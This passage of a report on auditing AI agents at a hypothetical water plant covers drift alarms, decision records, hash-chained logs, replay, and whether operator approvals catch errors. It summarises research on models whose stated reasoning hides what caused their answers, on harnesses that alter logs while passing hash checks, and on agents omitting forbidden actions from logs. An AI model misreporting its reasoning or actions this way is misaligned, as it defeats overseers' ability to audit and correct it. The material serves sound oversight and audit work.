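Here *e*ₜ is the error on day *t*, *k* is the allowance, and the alarm sounds when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*. The plant sets *k* at 0.05 and *h* at 0.30 mg/L. The sum grows by 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 each day. It reaches 0.30 on the sixth day, which equals the limit but does not exceed it, and 0.35 on the seventh, when the alarm sounds. By then the agent has made 2,016 decisions. To detect overdosing as well, the plant would run a second sum with the sign of the errors reversed.

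Real errors vary from day to day. If they were independent and normally distributed around their mean, with a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L, the daily tolerance would take about 44 days on average to detect the shift, and the cumulative sum would take about seven.

An error of 0.10 mg/L may be enough to miss the disinfection requirement. At the agent's lowest dose and the usual flow, 0.3 mg/L of chlorine remained in the water for 60 minutes, so concentration multiplied by time was 18, above the required 15. If the water uses up another 0.10 mg/L and the dose stays the same, only 0.2 mg/L remains and the product falls to 12.

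The auditor should check who chose the allowance, and why. A common choice, used here, is half the smallest shift that matters. With an allowance of 0.10, the sum would stay at zero and the alarm would never sound. The auditor should also check what the plant feeds into the sum. CISA recommends statistical process control, the family of methods that includes CUSUM, but its example is a check for outliers in a system's output. The drifting agent's doses would look normal in that check, and their error would show up only when they were compared with a measurement of what the water needed.

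### Whether drift should count as a change

There is a good case for not counting drift in source water as a change to the system. Change procedures assume that someone proposes a change and someone else can refuse it, but nobody can refuse a change caused by rain. Source water also varies every day, so a plant that reviewed every variation would do little else, and its reviewers would soon approve everything without reading it. On this view, drift should be handled as maintenance, as it is when a sensor gradually loses its calibration.

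The argument for counting a change in the raw water is that reviews are meant to check whether the grounds for an earlier approval still hold. The director approved the agent because it had dosed well in tests on water like that in its training data. If the water is now different, those tests are weaker evidence of how the agent will perform, just as they would be if the supplier had replaced the model. The process safety appendix already treats a change of raw material as a change, and water is this plant's raw material.

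The argument for counting drift as a change seems stronger, provided the plant sets a threshold in advance. Variation below the threshold is normal operation. When the CUSUM alarm sounds, the plant opens a change request to decide whether to keep using this agent on this water. Until someone decides, the agent can work in approval mode, or operators can dose by hand. A planned event, such as a switch to another river, should go through review before it happens.

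The drift threshold sets how much drift is allowed without a review, so raising it should also require a review. If the plant treats drift only as a maintenance issue, a technician can reset the alarm and close the job, and nobody with authority has to decide whether the agent should continue.

### What has to come from the supplier

Suppliers hold much of the evidence about their models. A plant first needs advance notice of each new version, with an identifier, a description of what changed and the supplier's test results, and the right to postpone the update. CISA wants AI vendors to disclose any sign that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and wants operators to control when AI features are on. It also advises updating AI models regularly with new plant data. That is sensible where models drift, but every update is another change to review.

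A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. In December 2025, CISA still held that AI software needed only the same minimum entries as other software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since added minimum elements for AI, which supplement the general list that CISA and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The AI elements include models, datasets and performance indicators, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* explains that the SBOM should describe each model's limitations and how its weights were produced.

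An auditor could compare the bills of materials for two dates to see whether the supplier had declared a different model or dataset. A bill is of little use unless the supplier reissues it with each version, because a silent update would leave it wrong with no visible sign of the error. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the G7 document to need adapting as AI develops, so a contract should specify which edition applies.

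The plant also needs the lineage of the training data, meaning where and when each part was collected and what the supplier removed. For the dosing agent, this would show that the data came from two dry years. Lineage matters again at each retraining because data collected since installation include the agent's own doses, and a model trained to imitate them could learn the agent's mistakes.

None of this helps if the plant has no right to see it. Morgan Lewis warns power companies that they remain responsible for proving compliance when a vendor does the work, and that failing to prove it often leads to a finding of non-compliance. During an on-site audit, they may need a vendor's documents overnight, or a vendor's expert to explain them. CIP-010-5 requires companies to verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so, but NERC places contract terms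 and vendor performance outside that requirement, so it doesn't guarantee companies this help. Verifying that a file came from the supplier also doesn't show that the new model is better than the old one.

A small water utility may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI company. It could still ask for a fixed copy of the model that runs on site, which it can hash and which changes only when its own staff install an update. If the supplier refuses, the utility can run its reference cases every day and assume that the model may change at any time. That possibility is a good reason to keep the agent in approval mode.

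### Evidence for each change

If the supplier replaces version 1.4 of the dosing model with version 1.5, the auditor should find the hashes of both versions, a change request dated before the installation, and the results of a retest. The plant should run both versions on the same cases and have an engineer explain the differences, especially those that occur in bad weather. The amount of testing needed depends on the change. The process safety appendix allows a checklist for minor, well-understood changes and suggests a hazard evaluation for complex ones. A corrected label on a screen needs only the checklist, while new weights need the full retest because nobody can tell from the weights how the doses will differ.

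Drift records should include the daily errors, the allowance and limit in force, and every alarm with the plant's response. The auditor can recalculate the sum from the laboratory results in a few minutes. A year without alarms is good evidence only if the laboratory kept sampling, so the auditor should look for gaps, particularly after storms.

The plant should also prove that it can return to an earlier version of the model. CISA advises owners to maintain a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup. In a rollback test, engineers restore version 1.4 on a test machine, run the reference cases and compare the answers with those recorded when it was approved. They must also restore that version's settings, because an old model with new sensor scaling could behave differently from both versions. If the model runs in the cloud, the contract must require the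 supplier to keep the old version available.

Rolling back to version 1.4 can fix a bad update, but it can't fix drift, because version 1.4 was trained on data from the same dry years. In the case of drift, the plant would need to return control to a conventional controller or to its operators.

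## What a record of a decision must contain

An auditor can use version records and hashes to check which model was running at the hypothetical plant on a given night. To judge a dose from that night, the auditor also needs the readings the model received, the limits in force and a record of what happened to the water afterwards. Plants already store much of this information, but usually without linking it to individual decisions.

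### What plants already record

A historian stores past readings and setpoints. An alarm and event log stores alarms, faults, and equipment starts and stops. The supervisory system also logs which operator changed which setting, when, and from what value to what. Operators write shift notes for the next shift.

At 03:10 on a rainy night, the hypothetical dosing agent proposes raising the dose from 1.50 to 1.80 mg/L. The agent may change the dose by no more than 0.1 mg/L at a time without approval, so the request goes to Keller, the operator on shift, who approves it. The plant's ordinary records then contain these entries.

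| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Historian | Dose setpoint 1.50 mg/L until 03:12, then 1.80; turbidity (cloudiness) of the source water 4.8 units at 03:10 |
| Alarm and event log | Connection to the turbidity meter lost at 02:31, restored at 03:25 |
| Operator actions | Keller accepted a request from the agent's account at 03:12:40 |
| Shift notes | Heavy rain since midnight. Agent wanted more chlorine, approved. |

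These entries show what happened and when, but they are misleading about what the agent knew. The turbidity meter stored its readings during the outage and sent them at 03:25, so the historian now shows 4.8 units for a moment when the agent's latest reading was 2.1, from 02:31. The alarm log might make an auditor suspect this, but it wouldn't prove it. None of the four records shows which other doses the agent compared, or that it asked Keller because of the step limit.

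Many historians also save space by storing a value only when it changes by more than a set amount. In the earlier storm example, such a historian would store no new setpoint for any of the agent's 72 decisions, even though the agent's mistake was leaving the dose unchanged.

### The fields of a decision record

A decision record is the stored data that lets someone reconstruct and judge one decision of an agent. CISA recommends logging timestamps, inputs and outputs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds the checks on the proposed action, any human approval, the exact command, its effects and the software version. A complete record of the 03:10 decision at the invented plant might look like this.

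| Field and what it holds | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| **Time:** when the agent read its inputs and decided, with a serial number | Inputs read 03:10:00; dose proposed 03:10:02; record 4,102 | Agent |
| **Agent and version:** its own identity, with hashes of the model and settings | Dosing agent; model 1.4; both hashes match the approved baseline | Agent, checked by the plant |
| **Inputs as received:** each value, when the instrument measured it, and any fault flag | Flow 300 m³ per hour (03:09); chlorine remaining 0.60 mg/L (03:09); temperature 11°C (03:09); turbidity 2.1 units (02:31, flagged as old); current dose 1.50 mg/L | Vendor gateway |
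| **Output:** the chosen dose, the result the model predicted, and the alternatives it compared | 1.80 mg/L, predicted to leave 0.80 mg/L; the alternative of 1.60 would leave 0.60 | Agent |
| **Limit checks:** each limit in force and the result | Range 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L: within. Step of at most 0.1 mg/L: exceeded. Plant state: allowed. Sent for approval | Agent |
| **Approval:** who approved which exact action, and for how long | Keller, 03:12:40; from 1.50 to 1.80 mg/L; valid until 03:15 | Supervisory system |
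| **Command sent:** the value that reached the equipment | 1.80 mg/L, accepted 03:12:41 | Pump controller |
| **Process response:** what the process did afterwards | Chlorine remaining 0.70 mg/L at 04:13 | Historian |

The last field is easy to get wrong because, at this flow, water takes an hour to pass through the contact tank. Water dosed at 03:13 comes out at about 04:13, after the agent has made twelve more decisions. If the plant filled in the chlorine reading from 03:14, it would be recording the result of a dose set an hour earlier.

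The approval must name the exact dose. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which a firm's agent emails a document after a user clicks to confirm in the agent's own chat window. The firm claims that a person approves every external email, and its policy requires each approval to name the recipient and the file. The firm's authorisation server holds no such approval for this email, so the email contradicts the claim. At the water plant, a record containing only a click on "accept", logged by the agent itself, would not show whether Keller had approved 1.80 or 2.80 mg/L.

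A single missing field can prevent an auditor from reaching any verdict. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome "undecidable", as distinct from compliance or violation. For example, if the plant's records omitted the current dose, nobody could tell whether the agent had kept to its step limit, even if the log contained thousands of decisions. Nian and colleagues also want logs to include blocked attempts and retries. If Keller had refused a request for 1.90 mg/L a minute earlier, the auditor should be able to see both that request and the later one.

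When an agent writes text, as a planning agent built on a language model does, the record needs a separate field for the agent's output. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) measured how often agents' actions contradicted their stated conclusions. The rate differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers inferred the conclusion with a simple phrase-matching rule or read it from an explicit decision tag. An auditor who had to search paragraphs for the chosen schedule could misidentify it in the same way.

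Plants can't yet take an agreed list of fields from a standard. The EU AI Act's article on logging doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, was only at the final draft stage in August 2026.

### Traceability, reproducibility, explanation and justification

People often call a decision "explainable" when they mean one of several things, and each needs different evidence.

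Traceability means that an auditor can follow the 1.80 mg/L from the pump's controller back to the model version, its inputs and the person who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) includes this link between technical history and approvals in its definition of an audit trail. Reproducibility means that rerunning model 1.4 on the stored inputs gives 1.80 mg/L again.

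An explanation identifies what caused the model to choose 1.80 mg/L rather than another dose, while a justification shows that the dose met the plant's criteria. Here 0.70 mg/L remained for 60 minutes, so concentration multiplied by time was 42, well above the required 15. An engineer can justify the dose this way without knowing how the model works. In the storm example, the dose of 1.2 mg/L would be wrong even if it were traceable, reproducible and fully explained by the dry-weather training data.

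Even after a model is trained to give better reasons, its stated reason can justify an action without explaining what caused it. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a model's stated reason for intervening with the correct one, using five categories. Further training raised the agreement score from 0.378 to 0.474, but the researchers warn that this does not show the text reflected the model's internal reasoning more faithfully.

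### What replay can establish

The dosing agent's model computes a dose directly from its readings, so the same model file and inputs should produce the same dose. This makes replay a strong test if the plant stored the inputs as the agent received them. Suppose the model gives 1.80 mg/L with the old turbidity reading and 1.90 mg/L with the correct one. An auditor who took the inputs from the historian would get 1.90 and might wrongly suspect that someone had altered the record or changed the model. With both sets of inputs, the auditor would learn that the lost connection lowered the dose by 0.10 mg/L.

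Language models are harder to replay because most of them choose words partly at random. The model gives each possible next piece of text a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of option *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose the planning agent must choose between starting the pumps at 02:00, which scores 2.0, and at 03:00, which scores 1.5. At a temperature of 1, it chooses 02:00 about 62 per cent of the time. At 0.2, it chooses 02:00 about 92 per cent of the time, and close to zero it nearly always chooses the higher-scoring time.

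Even with the model's temperature setting at zero, its answers can differ between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digit, and a shared server may change the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. That tiny difference can change which option the model picks when two are nearly tied. Some set-ups can avoid this variation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with downloadable weights, run twice under the same conditions, produced identical text in every test case. A plant that runs its own copy of a model therefore has a better chance of exact replay than one that uses a supplier's cloud.

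If exact replay fails, the auditor can run the model repeatedly to estimate how often it gives the recorded answer. If the recorded schedule never appears in 30 runs, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the replayed model produces it less than about 10 per cent of the time. That would be a reason to check whether the model, the prompt or an input differed on the night, but it wouldn't prove that any of them did.

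Repeated runs can also test a proposed explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why a language model misdescribed a short computer program in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, and it was obtained without asking the model for its reasons. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal state, but none helped another AI system predict the results of such edits. For now, an auditor will probably learn more from changing the inputs and running the model again than from these tools.

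### Whether stated reasons are audit evidence

A language model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A supplier might offer this text as evidence of why the planning agent chose a schedule. To test whether it is "faithful", meaning that it reflects what drove the answer, researchers need cases where they already know one cause of the answer. They usually create these by planting a hint in the prompt.

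In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user (41,832 runs in total). When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues that Young extended, the rates were 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

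The exact rates are uncertain. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so the rates may differ for decisions such as pumping schedules, and suppliers have since released newer models. But even the best model tested left out a known cause in about one case in ten, and an auditor reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is one of those cases.

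Which text the plant keeps also matters. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A plant that stored only the final answer would lose most of these mentions. Li and colleagues warn that a provider's summary of the reasoning can also drop doubts and corrections, or make the argument look more coherent than it was. The plant should therefore record whether the text is the raw reasoning, a summary or an explanation written for users.

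A reviewer who has the full text can still miss a mistake in it. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to grade another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On 59 new cases it graded 42 per cent correctly, while marking every analysis "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. Across the three models it graded, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A plant should not assume that a second AI system will catch the planning agent's errors by reading its reasoning.

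The best reply to these results is that reasons can be useful without being complete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its next one. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why, and the observer, another model, predicts its judgement of a similar patient. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

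gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 76 per cent, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20 per cent of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five observers into a wrong prediction.

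Stated reasons therefore seem useful for finding errors but too weak to prove what caused a decision. Financial auditors already treat employees' answers this way. If the planning agent's text gives cheap electricity at 04:00 as the reason for its schedule, but the stored prices show that 02:00 was cheaper, the text has helped the auditor find an error quickly. If 04:00 was the cheapest hour, the auditor still doesn't know whether the price caused the choice. To find out, the plant could rerun the case 30 times with equal prices at every hour and see whether the agent still picks 04:00.

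Researchers disagree about whether to log reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Logging it seems better where the contract allows, with the reasoning kept in a separate field labelled as the agent's own account. But a model's statement that a document influenced it doesn't prove that it did, so the plant should also store the document. The auditor can then remove it and run the case again.

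A buyer can ask the supplier for its own faithfulness tests, although results from different suppliers may be hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic and OpenAI both report such tests but differ in how they run and present them, while Google DeepMind does not systematically include them in its safety framework reports.

### How a hash chain protects the log

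All of this evidence depends on nobody having altered the records. A common protection is to link them with hashes, the short codes that also identify model files. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the software computes each record's hash from the previous record's hash, the serial number and the record's contents:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, contentsₙ)

Three records from the invented plant might look like this, with the hashes shortened to four characters.

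| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,101 | 03:05, dose 1.50 mg/L | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 4,102 | 03:10, dose 1.80 mg/L | 7c20 | e95b |
| 4,103 | 03:15, dose 1.80 mg/L | e95b | 18d4 |

Suppose someone later changes the dose in record 4,102 to 1.60 mg/L. When the auditor recomputes that record's hash, the result is no longer e95b. If the person also replaces the stored hash, the new one doesn't match the "previous hash" in record 4,103. To hide the change, the person would have to recompute the hash of every later record.

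A person with full control of the log can rewrite the chain so that it passes every check. The plant therefore has to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone outside, such as its auditor, a practice called anchoring. With daily deposits, an intruder could still rewrite up to 288 recent records without detection. Hourly deposits reduce that to 12.

Bindschaedler and colleagues anchored their log on a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 records. At that rate, the dosing agent's log would cost about $2.40 a year. They think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed beforehand on whom to trust. For an internal audit, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

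### Why a perfect chain can contain a false record

An anchored hash chain shows that nobody has changed the deposited records since the deposit, but not that they were true or complete when the software wrote them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coding agent. The harness, the program that runs the agent, also writes the agent's log. The researchers added a hash chain, then made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

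Logs can also be incomplete without anyone interfering. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, dropped some of the model's tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, and nothing in the logs revealed the gaps. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote to the log.

Readers often miss alterations to a log, even when they read carefully. When the researchers altered one detail in each of 115 logs, human readers noticed 37 per cent of the changes. One AI reader flagged 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered logs. Comparing each log with a second one kept outside the harness worked much better. In one set of runs, this revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. These were coding agents in a test environment, so the detection rates may not carry over to a plant, but the reason the second log helps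 should. Zhao proves that if an agent can leave a forbidden action out of its log, a history with that action and one without it can produce identical logs, so no rule based only on that log can distinguish the two histories.

A plant's equipment already keeps a second log, so the auditor can compare the dosing agent's records with the pump controller's. A command without a decision record suggests that the agent's log is incomplete or that something else used the agent's account. If a decision record has no matching command, that suggests a failed write or an invented entry. The auditor can also count the records, because the agent's fixed schedule should produce 288 in a full day, including those for decisions that left the dose unchanged.

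The controller's log records only commands, so the auditor has to check the agent's inputs against laboratory samples taken at the same times. The data historian can't provide this check because it uses the same chlorine sensor as the agent. A hash chain doesn't help either, since it preserves wrong readings along with correct ones.

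## Whether human approval works as a safeguard

The decision record from 03:10 shows that Keller approved the higher dose, but not whether Keller checked anything first. About six of the dosing agent's decisions a day go to an operator for approval, and the plant counts that approval as a safeguard. The auditor has to find out whether operators would refuse a bad recommendation.

### What an operator needs in order to refuse

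Approval reduces risk only if the operator has the right information, enough time, the skill to judge the recommendation, the authority to refuse it and a reason to check it.

Keller probably lacked the information to judge the new dose. The agent was working from a turbidity reading that was 39 minutes old, and a screen showing only the old and new doses would not have shown this. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. At this plant, a hand-held turbidity test would have revealed the problem.

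Keller answered in 2 minutes and 38 seconds, which is enough time to read five values on a quiet night. Six requests a day may be manageable when spread out, but they come in clusters because the agent mostly proposes large steps when the water is changing quickly. Other alarms go off at the same time. Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing* describes a plant upset that produces 30 to 70 alarms a minute, far more than anyone can respond to meaningfully. An auditor should therefore look at approvals from the worst nights of the year rather than the average.

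Operators' skill is harder to judge. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners about alarms and AI, including engineers, vendors and consultants (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024, poster). The interviewees often struggled with tasks after detecting an anomaly, such as diagnosing an alarm's cause. An operator approving a dose faces a similar task, because a falling chlorine reading can mean dirtier water or a faulty sensor, and the right dose depends on which. The interviewees also had little trust in vendors' technology, which might make them careful approvers at first. However, the study was about detecting cyberattacks, and 18 interviews cannot show how common these difficulties are.

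Operators also need to be able to refuse approval without first asking the manager who bought the agent. Even people who notice a problem sometimes go along with the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recounts how US Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq War followed their system's threat classifications even though they had seen errors in some of its displays. The system fired on two friendly aircraft, and three aircrew died.

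People are less likely to look for a reason to refuse an AI's suggestion when refusing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. If Keller can accept a dose with one click but has to calculate another and write a justification to refuse, the screen encourages acceptance. The plant could instead ask operators to enter their own dose before they see the agent's.

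### Approving, supervising and reviewing afterwards

The term "human in the loop" covers several arrangements that protect the plant to different degrees. An operator may approve each action beforehand, or may supervise an autonomous agent and step in. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow this kind of supervision. In a third arrangement, someone reviews the decisions later.

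Supervision depends on operators noticing problems. CISA advises caution where AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. In the storm example, the agent left the dose unchanged, so there was no new setpoint to draw an operator's attention. A review the next morning can find a repeated fault, but only after water treated under up to 288 decisions has left the plant.

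The auditor should test approval, supervision and later review separately, to find out how many bad recommendations operators refuse, how long they take to notice a fault that triggers no alarm, and whether anyone changed the agent or its limits as a result of a review. Good evidence about a plant's six daily approvals does not show how well anyone supervises the other 282 decisions.

### 2,180 acceptances out of 2,190

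Over a year, the hypothetical agent refers 2,190 decisions to operators, who accept 2,180 and refuse 10. The plant manager says the agent is excellent and the operators caught its few mistakes. A sceptical auditor suspects that the operators click "accept" nearly every time without checking.

Suppose the agent is wrong in a fraction *e* of its *N* referrals, operators catch a fraction *d* of the wrong ones, and they never refuse a good one. Then

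refusals = *N* × *e* × *d*

The log gives only the product of *e* and *d*, so very different plants can produce the same log.

| | Excellent agent, careful operators | Weaker agent, careless operators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Share that operators catch | 100% | 10% |
| Refusals in the log | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptances in the log | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| Wrong doses that reach the pump | 0 | 90 |

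Operators may also refuse good recommendations, so even the ten refusals do not prove that anyone caught an error. A written reason such as "chlorine already high, sensor reading old" is evidence that the operator checked the recommendation, unlike "pump under maintenance".

Laboratory samples can distinguish the two columns. If the plant samples the treated water after 100 randomly chosen approvals, allowing for the hour in the contact tank, it has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 90 wrong doses. But if all 100 doses are right, the auditor has learned only that the agent was good that year. The operators could still have accepted everything unread, and the samples would not show it because the agent's doses were right.

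### Experiments on people who check automation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes one of the experiments closest to a control room. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system and repair its faults. Fourteen worked by hand, and the other 42 used one of three versions of a software aid that diagnosed each fault. One version worked much like approval mode, carrying out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that they should check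 it. After 18 correct diagnoses, it gave a wrong one.

Eighteen of the 42 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, including 5 of the 14 whose aid worked like approval mode. Of the 14 who worked by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings they needed to recognize the aid's error, so a log of their clicks would have looked like a thorough check. Manzey and colleagues think that many of them looked at the numbers without taking them in.

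This limits what an auditor can conclude from the time operators spend on approvals. The students who later caught the error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading until the aid was wrong, when those who caught it slowed down. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey got a different result with 23 students on a similar simulator (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008). After 11 correct diagnoses, 74 per cent of the students followed a false one. Those students had checked 49 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 89 per cent for those who caught the false diagnosis. A record of hasty checks is therefore a warning sign, but careful checks are only weak evidence that operators will catch an error.

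All of these participants were students with a few hours of practice, and licensed operators might do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found bias, but much less.

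*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a counterexample, an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. After a run of ten correct suggestions, 12 of 40 were wrong. That error rate is far higher than a plant would tolerate, so the figures don't transfer directly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, also concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Experience probably reduces the problem at the invented plant, but a register of licences cannot show by how much.

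A more reliable agent may make the operators who approve its actions worse at catching its errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* says that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually right, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. If the agent is wrong ten times a year, each of the plant's 14 operators gets, on average, less than one chance a year to practise catching an error.

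CISA suggests that operators ask AI systems to document how they reached their outputs so that people can check them, but this could backfire. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested explanations on people supervising drones and found that they made automation bias worse. Five domain experts accepted a wrong action and believed there was a person in the scene. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that fluent text from a language model could be even more persuasive, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. An approval screen should show the readings and their ages before any explanation.

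### Testing operators with planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether operators catch bad recommendations is a seeded-error test, in which the plant inserts wrong recommendations and counts how many the operators refuse. The safest place to run it is a simulator with a copy of the control-room screens. The plant can also run the test on shift, using software that shows the operator a wrong recommendation and blocks the answer from reaching the pump, while a second licensed operator handles the agent's real recommendation. The plant should tell the first operator that it was a test immediately after they answer, before they act on the false information in some other way. Engineers must also confirm that the block works, with the pump isolated, before they rely on it.

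Suppose operators catch 20 planted errors out of 20. If their true detection rate is *d* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is

*d*²⁰

To find the lowest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

*d* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

If operators catch all 20 errors, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least about 86 per cent of errors like these. They might still miss one in ten, since a crew that catches 90 per cent of errors would catch all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. One miss would lower the bound to about 78 per cent. To show a rate of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence, the operators would have to catch 59 out of 59.

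This bound describes the crew as a whole. If one of the 14 operators accepts everything and the others never miss an error, 20 randomly assigned tests would still produce a perfect score about 23 per cent of the time. The plant can avoid this by giving every operator at least one test. The bound also applies only to errors like the planted ones. Anyone would refuse a dose of 30 mg/L, so the engineers should plant the kind of mistake the agent would really make, such as a dry-weather dose after heavy rain. Some tests should come late in a busy night shift, even though plants will prefer to run them on calm days, when operators have the most time.

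Operators may also know that a test is under way, and even one failure can change how they behave. When Bahner and colleagues had their aid fail to announce a fault, 80 per cent of the students who had never seen it fail missed the fault. The second time, only 22 per cent did. The first planted error may therefore be the best measure of normal behaviour, because it alerts operators to later ones. If the agent makes ten real mistakes a year, planting another 20 triples the number that operators encounter.

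Occasional tests throughout the year give operators a reason to check, which is a problem for measurement but useful for safety. The effect seems to be specific to the type of error, though. Another group of students, who had seen the aid miss faults during training, became better at spotting missed faults but no better at rejecting false diagnoses. So tests with missing alarms would probably not make operators better at refusing wrong doses.

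When an operator misses a wrong recommendation, the plant should find out why. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the students had seen. They concluded that people follow wrong advice because they skip checks, discount information that contradicts the advice, or look at the information without taking it in. An operator who skipped the check may need more time, while one who saw the contradiction and accepted the advice anyway may not feel free to refuse.

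### Losing the skill to dose by hand

Before the plant installed the agent, its 14 operators made 4,380 dose changes a year, or about 313 each. Now they mostly accept the doses the agent proposes. If operators choose a dose themselves only after refusing the agent's, each does so less than once a year.

Manzey and colleagues found some evidence that such a change matters. After about two hours with the aid, the students had to work by hand again. Those whose aid had only given diagnoses or advice kept the system within its limits much better than at the start, as expected after practice. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than at the start, though their ability to diagnose faults had not suffered. The researchers call these indications weak, and two hours in a laboratory can't show what a year of approvals does to a licensed operator. Still, the decline was in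 carrying out the work, which operators no longer do in approval mode, and someone who can no longer dose by hand will find it harder to refuse a dose.

### When a required approval does harm

Supporters of more autonomy argue that people are slow and make mistakes too. When the aid in the first experiment was right, students using it diagnosed nearly 100 per cent of faults correctly, against about 91 per cent for those working by hand. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 people in a simulated chemical control room and report in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that AI support lowered perceived workload and improved situational awareness. They also cite an experiment with 32 graduate students in which a support system for nuclear plants cut errors and decision time by 25 per cent each. These results favour giving operators good advice,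 but they don't show that removing the operator would be safer.

Wrongful refusals are a more serious objection. Suppose ten of the 2,190 recommendations are wrong and operators catch 86 per cent of them, which prevents about nine wrong doses a year. If operators also refuse nine of the 2,180 good recommendations (0.4 per cent) and choose worse doses instead, the approval step has no net benefit. A more accurate agent makes fewer errors for operators to catch, so even fewer wrongful refusals would cancel the benefit.

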